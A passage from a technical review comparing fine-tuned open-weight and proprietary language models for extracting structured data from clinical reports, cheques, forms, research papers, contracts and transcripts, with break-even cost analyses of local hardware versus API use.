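A year earlier, *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale* (Woo, Burkhart and colleagues, 2025) had reported large gains from synthetic data. The team gave Llama 3.1 70B 10,000 real discharge summaries from a Boston hospital and asked it to write questions like those used to decide whether a patient can join a clinical trial. For each question, the model also supplied the answer, the passage that supported it, an explanation and a difficulty rating. This produced about 634,000 questions, including many that could not be answered from the summary. The team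 then used them to train smaller Llama models with LoRA on 4-bit weights.

The table shows balanced accuracy on 23 questions that the researchers wrote themselves and answered by hand for 100 later notes from the same hospital.

| Model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (the teacher) | 88.7% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.9% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 78.4% |

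The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than its teacher, although their intervals overlap (90.9–96.1% and 84.3–92.6%). A student can beat its teacher here because writing a question about a given passage is easier than finding the passage that answers a given question, so the training labels could be better than the teacher's own test answers. The student was also trained to recognise when a note doesn't contain the answer. On a sample of the synthetic questions, a version trained without unanswerable questions got every unanswerable yes/no question wrong.

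On records from a different Boston hospital system, the teacher model still outperformed the trained 8-billion-parameter model. Training improved the smaller model there only when the data included both the unanswerable questions and the supporting passages and explanations. Without either, the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

"Synthetic" means different things in these two studies. At Emory, GPT-4o generated the reports, whereas Woo and colleagues used real notes and had a model generate only the questions and answers. Their method is closer to Emory's distillation, in which a stronger model also labelled real text, and if it is treated as distillation, the two studies agree.

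This probably explains much of the difference. The best evidence is from the Emory study, in which the number of reports, the teacher and the student were the same for both data sources, and only the real reports helped. Invented reports may lack the odd phrasings and rare combinations of findings in real ones, but Mansuri and colleagues had too few rare cases to test this. Woo and colleagues did find that their teacher wrote repetitive questions. In a held-out set of 42,498 questions, 666 were about a six-minute walking test, and none of those could be answered from the notes. Real notes would have kept the documents varied despite the repetitive questions.

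Other differences could have contributed. Even the smaller training sets that Woo and colleagues tried, with up to 100,000 questions, were about 50 times the size of Emory's. Their examples also included explanations, which Emory's lacked. To isolate the effect of inventing the documents, researchers would have to write the same questions about real and invented notes and train one model on each set.

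### Training on human labels alone

A hospital can also train a model without a teacher model. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025) presented Strata, a software library for training a model on reports that people have labelled, in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*. They used it to train Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on four sets of American reports, which covered breast, kidney and bone marrow pathology and prostate scans. A report counted as correct only if every field matched the first human annotator's labels.

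| Reports | Test reports | Second annotator | GPT-4, untrained | Llama 8B, untrained | Llama 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 294 | 75.5% | 84.0% | 42.9% | 91.5% |
| Kidney | 72 | 83.3% | 80.6% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Prostate | 130 | 83.1% | 93.1% | 28.5% | 91.5% |
| Bone marrow | 218 | 85.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 89.4% |

The trained model was non-inferior to the second annotator on all four test sets. Liu and colleagues based each non-inferiority margin on the size of the test set, which allowed a shortfall of 5.9 points for bone marrow and 13.5 for kidneys. This method is backwards because it gave the smallest test the most lenient standard. The flaw matters little here, since the trained model scored higher than the second annotator on every set.

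The comparison with the second annotator also favors the model because the first annotator's labels served as the reference. A model trained on labels made in the same way can learn habits that the second annotator never saw. The gap was largest in identifying which tissue a breast report described, where the model scored 99.0% and the second annotator 87.8%. Many of the annotator's errors were lymph nodes overlooked in a long report. For this kind of task, the model's advantage may be real, because it processes every line the same way, while a medical student can get tired.

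Liu and colleagues also retrained the model on a quarter and on half of each training set. It matched the second annotator with 100 breast, 43 prostate and 72 bone marrow reports, and with the full training set of 95 kidney reports. These numbers exclude the 71 to 293 reports per set used to write the prompts and choose the training settings. A hospital also needs labelled reports for the final test, so it should plan to label a few hundred in total, still far fewer than the 6,000 or more that an earlier system for breast pathology needed.

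The learning rate and the training data need to be chosen with care. Average accuracy was 89.3% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but fell to 80.3% when the rate was ten times lower and to 5.0% when it was ten times higher. Training one model on all four sets together lowered accuracy on the smallest set, kidney reports, to 73.6%. This was slightly below the untrained model, while a model trained on kidney reports alone reached 87.5%.

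### What distillation still requires from a vendor

Distilling from a proprietary model reduces a hospital's dependence on the vendor but doesn't remove it. Mansuri and colleagues removed identifying details from 2,000 reports and sent them to GPT-4o through its API. The trained model could then label any number of reports locally. Generating synthetic reports also required sending real ones, because each request to GPT-4o included three as examples. If the hospital later adds a field to extract, it has to send reports to the vendor again or find another source of labels.

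An open-weight teacher, such as the one Woo and colleagues used, avoids the problem if the hospital has the hardware to run it. The hospital needs the extra memory only while it creates the training data. Human labels also avoid the problem, but they take annotators' time.

Vendors may also restrict what customers do with a model's output. Woo and colleagues chose an open-weight teacher partly because they thought deploying a model trained on GPT-4's output would probably break OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract for business customers, the Services Agreement, is less strict. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI bars customers from using output to develop models that compete with its products, but makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer doesn't distribute or sell access to them.

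A private model that labels head-CT reports seems to fit this exception. If the hospital shared the trained weights with another hospital or published them, it would lose the exception and have to argue that the model doesn't compete with OpenAI's products. Under the same contract, customers can't send identifiable patient data ("protected health information" in US law) unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum, and even then they can't use some of OpenAI's services for it.

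ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lists a newer version of the agreement that took effect on 1 January 2026. A hospital should read the current contract rather than rely on research papers, which may describe an old version or, like the one by Woo and colleagues, cite the general terms of use instead of the business agreement.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The Emory team and Liu and colleagues each compared an open-weight model trained for the task with a proprietary model that was not. This fairly tests whether a hospital can match the service it would otherwise buy while keeping its reports on site, but it can't show which model would be better if both had the same training.

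Customers can train some proprietary models too. OpenAI's 2025 agreement explicitly allows them to use output to fine-tune models through OpenAI's own service, and its *Service Terms* still refer to customers' fine-tuning files. A hospital would have to check which models the service covers and send the vendor its training reports and every report it later wanted to process.

Training GPT-4o on its own labels would have improved it little, so a fair test at Emory would have needed many more labels from radiologists. Liu and colleagues already had human labels for hundreds of reports. They could have trained a proprietary model on these, or put a few labelled reports in GPT-4's prompt without any training. Instead, they gave GPT-4 instructions they had tuned for the open-weight models. Written guidelines alone made GPT-4o more precise in the Munich stroke study, so better prompting might have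 closed much of the gap.

That gap was small on most of the report sets. The trained Llama got 22 more breast reports right than GPT-4, 5 more kidney reports and 6 more bone marrow reports, but 2 fewer prostate reports, so it was clearly better only on the breast reports. Liu and colleagues did not test any untrained open-weight model with more than 13 billion weights. A hospital with enough memory to run a larger model might get similar accuracy without labelling any training reports, and should try that before training one.

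## Results in finance, materials science and public administration

Nearly all the tests so far used medical text. Cheques and application forms have boxes in fixed positions, research papers have results in tables, and a commercial contract can run to 300,000 characters. A model that extracts information accurately from clinical notes may do worse on these documents because it must also match each value to its label.

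### Eleven systems on 750 cheques

*Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems at the insurer John Hancock as part of a framework for choosing between them on accuracy, speed and cost. The systems had to extract the payee, amount, date and bank from images of cheques. Most were vision-language models, which take an image of the page as input and need no separate text-recognition software. The cheques were all computer-generated, 2,998 for training and 750 for testing. The team trained the open-weight models and ran the proprietary ones with instructions only.

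| System | Weights | F1 | Cheques with all four fields right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, trained | open | 0.985 | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, trained | open | 0.983 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5 | proprietary | 0.928 | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untrained | open | 0.921 | 50.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 0.909 | 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | proprietary | 0.857 | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, untrained | open | 0.847 | 24.5% |

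Without fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored within one F1 point of GPT-5 and extracted every field correctly from more cheques than any proprietary system. Fine-tuning then raised it well above all of them. The team repeated the fine-tuning on three random splits of the data and got almost the same scores, so the gain did not depend on one lucky split. But the test cheques came from the same generator as the training cheques, with new names, amounts and backgrounds, so the fine-tuned models had been trained on similar cheques, unlike the proprietary models.

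### Why the proprietary models got dates wrong

The date was the hardest field for four of the five proprietary systems, with F1 scores ranging from 0.468 for Claude to 0.791 for GPT-4.1. The fifth, Microsoft's document service, scored slightly lower on the payee (0.780) than on the date (0.795). The trained Qwen models scored about 0.96 on the date. Patel and colleagues explain that Claude and GPT-4.1 tended to return everything on the cheque that looked like a date. Claude returned 304 correct dates and 686 incorrect ones, which is at least 240 more dates than there were cheques.

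Listing every date on a cheque can't be the whole explanation, because a model that did so would have included the right one. If each cheque has one correct date, Claude did not give it on 446 of the 750 cheques. The paper reports Claude's recall on dates as 0.99, but 304 correct dates out of 750 would normally give 0.41. The scoring apparently counted a wrong date as a false positive but not also as a false negative, which inflates F1 for any system that misreads values. The share of cheques with all four fields correct is a safer measure of accuracy.

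The team tried five changes to GPT-4.1's prompt, including a fixed date format and examples of rotated cheques, but accuracy on dates rose only from about 79% to 81%. They conclude that the prompt was not the main problem. However, none of the changes, as described, specified which date to report if there were several. The trained models could learn this from their training examples.

### Checkboxes on insurance forms

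The team also trained the open-weight models on 4,000 computer-generated insurance applications with 36 fields each. On 1,000 test forms, both Qwen models got 92.7% of the fields right, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4.1, which was not trained on these forms. The paper breaks down the scores by type of field for GPT-4.1 and for SmolVLM, a trained open-weight model with 500 million weights. The last column multiplies the difference between the two models' scores on each type of field by that type's share of the 36 fields.

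| Type of field | Number | SmolVLM 500M, trained | GPT-4.1 | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkboxes | 9 | 0.987 | 0.476 | +0.128 |
| Names, dates and other short text | 22 | 0.929 | 0.934 | −0.003 |
| Free-form text | 5 | 0.583 | 0.560 | +0.003 |
| All fields | 36 | 0.895 | 0.768 | +0.127 |

Checkboxes account for nearly all of the gap between the two models, which tie on text. The paper gives no such breakdown for Qwen, but even a perfect score on checkboxes would explain at most 0.131 of its 0.159 lead, so Qwen must also have been ahead on the other fields, by about 4 points on average.

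GPT-4.1 may have read more boxes correctly than its score indicates. Its overall accuracy rose from 0.738 to 0.768 when the team accepted "true" as a match for "yes", and other differences in wording may still be counted as errors. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt would be easy to try before training a model.

### Cheques that the models had not seen before

Patel and colleagues then ran four of the trained models on 400 Indian-style cheques from a public dataset, which had different banks and put the day before the month in dates. Qwen 3B's score fell from 0.983 to 0.593, and it returned the date "06/05/2024" for all 400 cheques.

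Every cheque in the training set was dated 2024, so the model could get the year right without reading it. This doesn't explain the fixed day and month, so the model seems to have stopped using the printed date at all on the new cheques. Training rewards any method that produces the right answers on the training examples, including a shortcut. A test set from the same source won't expose the shortcut, because it works there too. A parser won't expose it either, since all 400 dates were valid. Counting how often each value appears would have caught this error, but not one that affected only a few documents.

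SmolVLM2, a model with 2.2 billion weights, declined less, from 0.906 to 0.788, while two smaller models fell to almost zero. But a model's score on one document type was a poor predictor of its score on another. SmolVLM2 had scored only 0.292 on the insurance forms after separate training, far below the related 500-million-weight model.

The team did not run the proprietary models or any untrained model on the Indian cheques, so some of the fall may reflect harder images. The Boston model performed worse than its teacher model on another hospital system's records, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to cheques. An institution that trains a model should test it on some documents from a branch, supplier or year that is missing from the training set.

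### Concrete recipes from research papers

Engineers who want to predict the strength of concrete need thousands of past recipes with their test results. A paper may list the chemistry of the cement in one table, the mixtures in another and their strengths in a third, with abbreviations defined somewhere in the text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics*, built a pipeline that splits the work into steps:

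1. A model finds the relevant tables and rewrites their headers in a simple form.
2. Further calls to the model expand abbreviations, convert units and give each column a standard name.
3. Search rules find sentences about the size of the specimens and how they were cured (kept moist while hardening), and the model extracts the values.
4. The pipeline joins everything into one record per mixture, with more than 100 fields.

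The team ran ten proprietary and seven open-weight models through the same pipeline, without training any of them, and scored them against 3,015 records that people had extracted from 58 papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest F1, 0.98, and GPT-4o reached 0.97. All 17 models scored above 0.85, and 12 of them, including at least two open-weight models, scored above 0.90. On values that are words instead of numbers, 16 models scored above 0.95, including at least six of the seven open-weight ones. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B did worse on some categories of numbers, mostly because they returned extreme values that a later check could easily catch.

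Some mistakes came from arithmetic. During development, a model treated "0.5% of binder mass" as half the mass, and another error converted 0.56 m²/g to 5.6 m²/kg instead of 560 m²/kg. The team reduced such errors by telling the models to calculate step by step and checking for implausible values afterwards.

The scores come from papers that were unusually easy to process. Li and colleagues started with more than 27,000 papers in web formats that label each table and section, then kept 278. They excluded papers with undefined abbreviations or confusing tables, and counted a number as right if it was within 5% of the true value. Accuracy would probably be lower on scanned reports.

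Processing a paper with GPT-4o cost $1.17 on average, compared with an estimated $7.20 for a person working 21.6 minutes at $20 an hour. The team gives no costs for the open-weight models, which it used through hosting services. The comparison leaves out the work of building the pipeline and checking the results against more than 120 other papers.

For models with adjustable reasoning, including GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, the team used the lowest setting. This could have lowered their accuracy, but the team did not test higher settings, so the effect is unknown.

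### Contracts and court judgments

In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models with reasoning on and off. They gave 4 proprietary models and 15 open-weight set-ups 4,128 questions about 102 commercial contracts, such as whether a contract grants a licence. The models had to copy out the relevant clause or answer "no related clause", which was the correct answer to about 70% of the questions.

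| Model | Weights | F1 | Existing clauses reported as absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | proprietary | 0.644 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 0.641 | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | open | 0.540 | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | open | 0.530 | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | proprietary | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 0.497 | 1.1% |

The paper concludes that proprietary models are more accurate. This is true of the two GPT models, but the open-weight Qwen3 8B had a higher F1 than Claude or Gemini. A law firm whose lawyers check every extracted clause might still prefer Claude or Gemini, because they rarely reported an existing clause as absent.

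Reasoning raised F1 by a point for Qwen3 8B but lowered it from 0.473 to 0.387 for Qwen3 14B and from 0.411 to 0.075 for Qwen3 4B. The low reasoning setting in the concrete study may therefore have done little harm, although copying a clause needs less reasoning than converting units.

The open-weight models in the contract test had at most 14 billion weights, so the test provides little evidence about the strongest open-weight models. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes an informal comparison in which legal experts judged how well models split court judgments into separate legal issues. They chose the large open-weight DeepSeek V3 as the best value among the models of acceptable quality, and found Llama 3.3 70B and smaller models less reliable.

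Training has given mixed results in law. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) report that a contract model trained by their employer, Onit, scored an F1 of 0.842, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.820 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.817. Onit can run this model on its own hardware. But the company tested its own product on only 24 contracts and gave no confidence intervals, so the 2-point lead could easily be chance. In *HKJudge*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on criminal judgments from Hong Kong, with tasks that included extracting charges, prison terms and fines. Training substantially improved two open-weight models, but they still performed worse than the commercial ones.

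### Transcripts from university applicants

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI in university admissions as high-risk. In *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, Schubert and Bießmann (2026) tested one such use on 100 academic transcripts from applicants to a German master's programme in data science. The models had to pick out the computer science and mathematics courses and return the field, name, grade and credits for each.

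In 30 set-ups, one of six text-recognition programs converted the page to text and one of five sizes of Qwen3 extracted the courses. Another five set-ups used a vision-language model on the page image. Qwen3 235B with the text-recognition program MinerU and Qwen2.5-VL 32B with images alone both reached the highest F1, 0.509. About three-quarters of the set-ups scored below 0.25.

The table shows F1 for Qwen3 with three of the text-recognition programs.

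| Qwen3 weights | MinerU | PP-OCRv5 | EasyOCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 4 billion | 0.427 | 0.170 | 0.080 |
| 14 billion | 0.465 | 0.222 | 0.088 |
| 32 billion | 0.501 | 0.169 | 0.108 |
| 235 billion | 0.509 | 0.324 | 0.112 |

The choice of text-recognition program mattered more than the size of the model. With MinerU, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 235-billion-parameter model with any other program. Schubert and Bießmann attribute this to MinerU's output, which keeps each table row together and marks the cells, so a grade stays next to its course. But scores with PP-StructureV3, which also marks table cells, never exceeded 0.179. Preserving the table is evidently not enough if the program misreads the text or puts it in the wrong order.

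Walser, Fadel Argerich and Fürst (2026), in *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document*, found that small local models work better with page images when documents have complex layouts. On nearly plain text, a lightweight text parser followed by a small text model was more accurate and used less energy.

The transcript scores are lower than they would be under most other scoring rules, because a row counted as correct only if all four fields matched exactly. If each field were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, only 52% of rows would pass. Course names also had to reproduce any spacing errors or wrong characters in the original. The paper's sample reference standard includes a course called "Programming for scientific theory computing", in which "theory" looks like a stray label from the next column, so a model that returned "Programming for scientific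 computing" would have had the whole row marked wrong.

Malformed output lowered some scores further, because the evaluation treated it as an empty table. This is probably why Gemma 3 27B scored 0.015, although it answered more than 92% of questions correctly on the Finnish hospital records. Leaving the grade out of the scoring raised F1 by less than 0.01 in some set-ups and by more than 0.1 in others. Grades were difficult because the transcripts used both letters and numbers, but many rows must have failed for other reasons.

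Even with these allowances, an admissions office could not use any of the 35 set-ups without checking every row. Schubert and Bießmann tested no proprietary model, so their results don't show whether paying for one would help.

### Letting a model write the questions

When a model extracts information by answering questions about a document, the wording of the questions can matter as much as the choice of model. Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh (2026), in *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries*, had one model write questions about each document and another answer them, on four sets of clinical and biomedical texts. The average F1 was 74.9 when GPT-OSS-120B wrote the questions and 76.1 when GPT-5.2 did, although GPT-OSS-120B cost less than a fortieth as much per token (a word or part of a word).

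Those scores come from a set-up in which the question writer could see the correct answers, which is useful for creating training data but impossible in normal use. Without the answers, GPT-OSS-120B fell to 45.7 and GPT-5.2 to 54.9 on the test set. Both did worse than fixed questions written by people, which scored 61.3. Qwen3 4B reached 62.7 after Sharif and colleagues trained it on questions that GPT-OSS-120B had refined with access to the answers.

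This training had mixed effects on other kinds of text. F1 rose from 46.5 to 55.3 on one set of long documents, barely changed on news reports, and fell from 59.1 to 52.8 on a set of short examples.

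## What each option costs and where the break-even lies

Two of the teams that trained open-weight models also estimated when running them would be cheaper than paying for an API, and their estimates differ by a factor of almost 6,000. Patel and colleagues put the break-even volume at about 439,000 cheques a month, or 5.3 million a year, while Mansuri and colleagues put it at about 900 head-CT reports a year. The estimates differ because the two teams charged very different costs to the local model. Their API prices were similar, at about $0.003 per cheque and $0.0024 per report.

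### The cost of each option over a year

Patel and colleagues add up the cost of an option as follows:

total cost = development + months × (volume × cost per document + fixed monthly cost)

Development is a one-time cost. For a trained open-weight model, it includes $6,000 to label about 3,000 training documents at $2 each, $7,500 for 50 hours of engineering at $150 an hour, and at least $1,500 to deploy the model. An API needs less development and has no fixed monthly cost, but the customer pays for every document. The team prices the open-weight models on a graphics card rented from Amazon around the clock at $1.006 an hour, or $734 a month. Until the card reaches capacity, each additional document adds almost nothing to the cost.

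The table shows the first year's cost at three monthly volumes. At a million cheques a month, the open-weight model needs a second card.

| Option | Development | 5,000 a month | 100,000 a month | 1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2 2.2B, trained | $15,000 | $23,800 | $23,800 | $32,600 |
| GPT-4.1 with separate text recognition | $8,000 | $8,200 | $11,600 | $44,000 |
| GPT-4.1 reading the image | $5,000 | $5,200 | $9,800 | $53,000 |

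### Discarding options before comparing prices

Patel and colleagues compare costs only after discarding options that fail on governance, accuracy or speed. Their example is an invented company that processes 100,000 cheques a month and allows only self-hosted models. The company requires an F1 of at least 0.85, valid output for 99% of documents, and an answer within five seconds for 95% of them.

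1. The self-hosting rule removes all six options that send documents to an outside service.
2. The accuracy requirement removes none of the four trained open-weight models that remain.
3. The speed limit removes both Qwen models, which would take 8 to 10 seconds on the rented card.
4. The rule on valid output removes the 500-million-weight SmolVLM, because software could not parse about 5% of its answers.

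Only SmolVLM2 is left, at $23,800 for the year. Patel and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 with text recognition would win at $11,600 without the self-hosting rule, but by their own figures the outside services take 12 to 40 seconds, so the speed limit would still exclude them. If the company dropped both rules, GPT-4.1 reading the image directly would be cheaper still, at $9,800.

The five-second speed limit also excludes a Qwen model that got every field right on 88% of the test cheques, while keeping SmolVLM2, which did so on 47%. A company that processes cheques overnight doesn't need this limit, and one that needs fast answers could rent a faster card, on which both Qwen models would pass. Institutions should therefore base each threshold on how they will use the output, because a careless choice can exclude the best option before anyone looks at its cost.

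### Deriving the break-even volume

To find the volume at which two options cost the same, set their total costs equal and solve for the volume:

break-even volume = (extra development cost + months × extra fixed monthly cost) / (months × saving per document)

SmolVLM2 costs $7,000 more to develop than GPT-4.1 with text recognition and $734 more a month to run, but it saves $0.003 on each document. Over 12 months, the break-even is:

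($7,000 + 12 × $734) / (12 × $0.003) = $15,808 / $0.036 ≈ 439,000 documents a month

Below that volume the API is cheaper. Spreading the development cost over three years lowers the break-even to about 309,000 documents a month. Even if development were free, the company would need about 245,000 documents a month to cover the rent on the card ($734 / $0.003).

The break-even point depends heavily on staff costs. Patel and colleagues calculate that it would be about 300,000 documents if the open-weight model cost $10,000 to develop and about 720,000 if it cost $25,000. With the original $15,000 and an extra $1,000 a month for operations, it would be about 770,000.

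The break-even estimate of 770,000 cheques a month is probably too low. At the speed the team assumes, one card that is busy 70% of the time can process about 736,000 cheques a month. The company would therefore need a second card before it reached 770,000, and the extra rent would raise the break-even to just over a million.

### Why the Emory estimate is so much lower

Mansuri and colleagues reach their figure in four steps:

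1. An average report takes 808 tokens of input and 42 of output. At GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 and $10 per million tokens, that costs $0.00244.
2. A graphics card costs $8,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for three years, or $0.67 an hour. Electricity adds $0.04. At an estimated 4,500 reports an hour, the local cost is $0.00016 per report.
3. Labelling 2,000 training reports with GPT-4o and training the model once costs about $6, or $2 a year over three years.
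4. Each report processed locally saves about $0.0023, so the hospital recovers the $2 after roughly 900 reports.

The second step explains the low result. At 4,500 reports an hour for 4,000 hours, the card would process 18 million reports a year. A hospital with only 900 reports a year would use it for 12 minutes, so the calculation would assign those reports 14 cents of the card's $8,000 price. That is reasonable if other projects keep the card busy for the rest of the year, but not if the hospital buys it for this task.

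The Emory paper doesn't calculate the break-even for a card that serves only this task, but its figures are enough to do so. The card costs $2,667 a year, and labelling and training add $2. Each report saves the API price minus electricity, or $0.00243:

($2,667 + $2) / $0.00243 ≈ 1.1 million reports a year

That is about 3,000 head-CT reports a day. OpenAI's batch service charges half price for work that can wait, which would raise the break-even to about 2.2 million.

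The paper also leaves out engineering time. The next table adds the staff costs that Patel and colleagues use to the Emory figures.

| Costs charged to the local model | Break-even, reports a year |
|---|---|
| A share of the card, plus $6 for labelling and training | 900 |
| The whole card | 1.1 million |
| The whole card and 50 hours of engineering | 2.1 million |
| The same, plus $1,000 a month for operations | 7.1 million |

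The last row comes to about 590,000 reports a month, which is well within the range for cheques. So the two studies agree when the same things are counted. A hospital with a half-idle card and a programmer already on the payroll is close to the first row, and one starting from nothing is close to the last.

GPT-4o would process 100,000 reports this short for $244, less than the cost of two hours of engineering. A hospital of ordinary size is unlikely to save much money on this task by running its own model, so it would need another reason to do so, such as privacy.

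### A wider estimate of on-premises costs

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar et al., 2025) measures the break-even in months instead of documents. It divides the price of the hardware by the monthly saving, which is the API bill minus the cost of electricity. For example, Llama 3.3 70B runs on one $15,000 card and can process 120 million tokens a month. That many tokens would cost $853 through the GPT-5 API, compared with $11 for electricity on the card, so the card pays for itself in 17.8 months.

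| Open-weight models | Hardware | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Small (24–32 billion weights) | $2,000 | 0.3–3 months |
| Medium (70–120 billion) | $15,000–30,000 | 2.3–34 months |
| Large (235 billion to 1 trillion) | $60,000–240,000 | 4.3–69 months |

The low end of each range comes from a comparison with Claude 4 Opus, by far the most expensive of the five proprietary models.

These figures assume that the hardware runs at full capacity throughout working hours. Pan and colleagues recommend small models to businesses that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and say these models break even in 0.3 to 3 months. But the 2.5-month figure for Qwen3 30B against GPT-5 is based on processing 114 million tokens a month. At 10 million, the same card would take about 29 months to pay for itself.

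The study also leaves out staff costs. At full capacity, Qwen3 30B saves about $790 a month compared with GPT-5, so spending $1,000 a month on operations would turn the saving into a loss.

Pan and colleagues also assume a workload unlike extraction, with two output tokens for every input token, whereas input made up 95% of the tokens in the Emory task. Vendors charge much less for input, so at the Emory ratio GPT-5's average price would drop from $7.08 per million tokens to $1.68. But a local card also reads text faster than it writes it, which would lower the cost per token of running a model locally. Without measured speeds for extraction, the ranges in the table are only a rough guide.

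### Open weights on another company's servers

An institution that pays a hosting company to run an open-weight model has no hardware to buy or maintain. *Inference Pricing*, the cloud company DigitalOcean's price list, covers both open-weight and proprietary models (checked on 1 December 2026). The table gives prices per million tokens, and the last column shows what it would cost at those prices to process 100,000 reports of the same length as Emory's.

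| Model | Weights | Input | Output | 100,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | proprietary | $0.10 | $0.50 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | proprietary | $0.10 | $0.50 | $10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open | $0.10 | $0.70 | $11 |
| Ministral 3 14B | open | $0.20 | $0.20 | $17 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $132 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | $2.00 | $10.00 | $204 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | proprietary | $2.00 | $10.00 | $204 |
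| GPT-4o | proprietary | $2.50 | $10.00 | $244 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | proprietary | $8.00 | $40.00 | $814 |

The last column is approximate because models divide text into tokens differently. It also leaves out reasoning tokens, which vendors bill as output. If GPT-OSS-120B generated 500 of them per report, its cost would rise from $11 to $46.

The two cheapest proprietary models in the table, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, cost slightly less than the cheapest open-weight model. They also cost less than the $16 that Mansuri and colleagues calculate for 100,000 reports on their own card. At Luna's price, a card bought only for this task would break even at about 29 million reports a year, more than the 18 million it could process. The Emory team did not test either model, so a hospital would first have to check that they label its reports well enough.

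Hosts can charge so little because they keep their cards busy with many customers' requests. *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a large operator running this model on H100 cards pays about $0.05 to $0.12 per million tokens. Emory's local cost is about $0.19 per million tokens, and only if the card is in use 4,000 hours a year.

The low token prices apply to the models in the host's catalogue. A hospital that has trained its own version can store it with DigitalOcean for $5 a month but has to rent a whole GPU to run it. An H100 costs $4.41 an hour, or about $3,200 for a month of continuous use. Renting by the hour for occasional batches is much cheaper. At the speed the Emory team assumes, 100,000 reports would take 22 hours and cost $98.

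Hosts of the same open-weight model can differ in price, accuracy and reliability. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 15 hosts of GPT-OSS-120B. An average test task costs between 7 and 76 cents, depending on the host. Accuracy relative to a reference copy of the model ranges from 78% to 104%. The two cheapest hosts failed to answer 12% and 32% of requests, so the customer would have to send many documents again. An institution should test the model on the host it plans to use, even if it has already tested it elsewhere.

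Hosts also drop models. An older DigitalOcean price list includes Llama 3.3 70B at $0.65 per million tokens, but the December list doesn't. Users who move to another host may pay a different price. Hospitals whose rules forbid sending text outside can't use an outside host at all.

### What falling prices do to a three-year purchase

The break-even formula divides by the saving per document, so if the API price falls to a tenth, the break-even volume rises about tenfold, or more if the local cost per document is not close to zero. Whether a hospital saves money by buying a card for three years therefore depends on API prices throughout that period.

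Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, and two years later the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. The slower rate is probably the better guide for extraction at the level of GPT-4o, which is more than two years old. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls five- to ten-fold a year.

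Customers don't get these savings automatically. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year. After adjusting for the models' ability, prices fell by about 40% a year, entirely because newer models offered more for similar money. The interval around that estimate runs from about 10% to 59%, and the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. Zhu's rate is lower than the others partly because it covers the whole market, while Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model at each level.

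The next table applies these rates to the $8,000 card bought only for head-CT reports. It starts from GPT-4o's current price and lowers the price once a year.

| Yearly fall in the API price | Break-even, reports a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 million |
| 7% (staying with one model) | 1.2 million |
| 40% (market average, adjusted for ability) | 1.7 million |
| 4.7-fold | 2.6 million |
| 13-fold | 3.1 million |

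Most of the savings come in the first year, before the API gets cheaper. With 1.1 million reports a year and API prices falling 4.7-fold annually, the card would save about $2,670 in the first year, $560 in the second and $110 in the third. The hospital would recover only about $3,300 of the $8,000 it spent over the three years. If saving money is the only reason to buy the card, it should pay for itself within about a year, which would require processing 3.3 million reports in that year.

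The choice of starting price matters even more than the trend. GPT-6 Luna already costs about a twenty-fourth as much per report as GPT-4o, so a hospital that compares local hardware with the model named in an old paper will greatly overestimate its savings. The same applies to the small models in the on-premises study. At full capacity and with that study's mix of tokens, Qwen3 30B breaks even with GPT-5 in 2.5 months but would take more than six years with GPT-6 Luna.

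A card can also gain value, because its owner can install newer models on it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer card trail the leading models by a year or less. The hospital might therefore get better accuracy from the same hardware, or the same accuracy from a smaller and faster model. Newer models won't make an underused card cheap, though. Renting a card for the first year costs more per hour but lets the hospital find out how much it will use one before buying.

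### Annotation, validation and staff

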